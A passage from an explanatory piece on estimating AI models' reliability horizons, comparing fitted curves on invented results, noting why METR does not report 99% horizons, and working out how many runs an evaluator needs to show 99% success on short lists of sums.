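| Weibull, k = 1.45, with a ceiling of 98.5% | None |

The third curve fits the invented results about as well as the first. With one failure in 100 runs on lists of five sums, we can't tell whether the model is 99% reliable on very short lists or never reaches that level. In METR's data, Weibull and log-logistic curves differ even more, by the factor of 20 mentioned earlier.

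METR doesn't report 99% horizons. It says measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and the results would be more sensitive to broken tasks and to the choice of method. It expects the 99% horizon to show a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons. Even if that is right, the growth rate alone isn't enough to work out how long the 99% horizon is at any given time.

Measuring N99 is easier with lists of sums, because a program can generate as many short lists as needed. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate at a given size is at least 99%, an evaluator needs 299 successes in 299 runs, or at most one failure in 473. A model with a true rate of 99.5% has only a 22% chance of passing the 299-run test, so planning more runs and allowing some failures is better.

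The scoring program also has to be extremely accurate, since rejecting one correct answer in 200 would use up half of the permitted failure rate. The runs take little compute, because 299 runs with lists of five sums contain about 1,500 sums, a quarter as many as the 20 longest lists in the 120-run plan.
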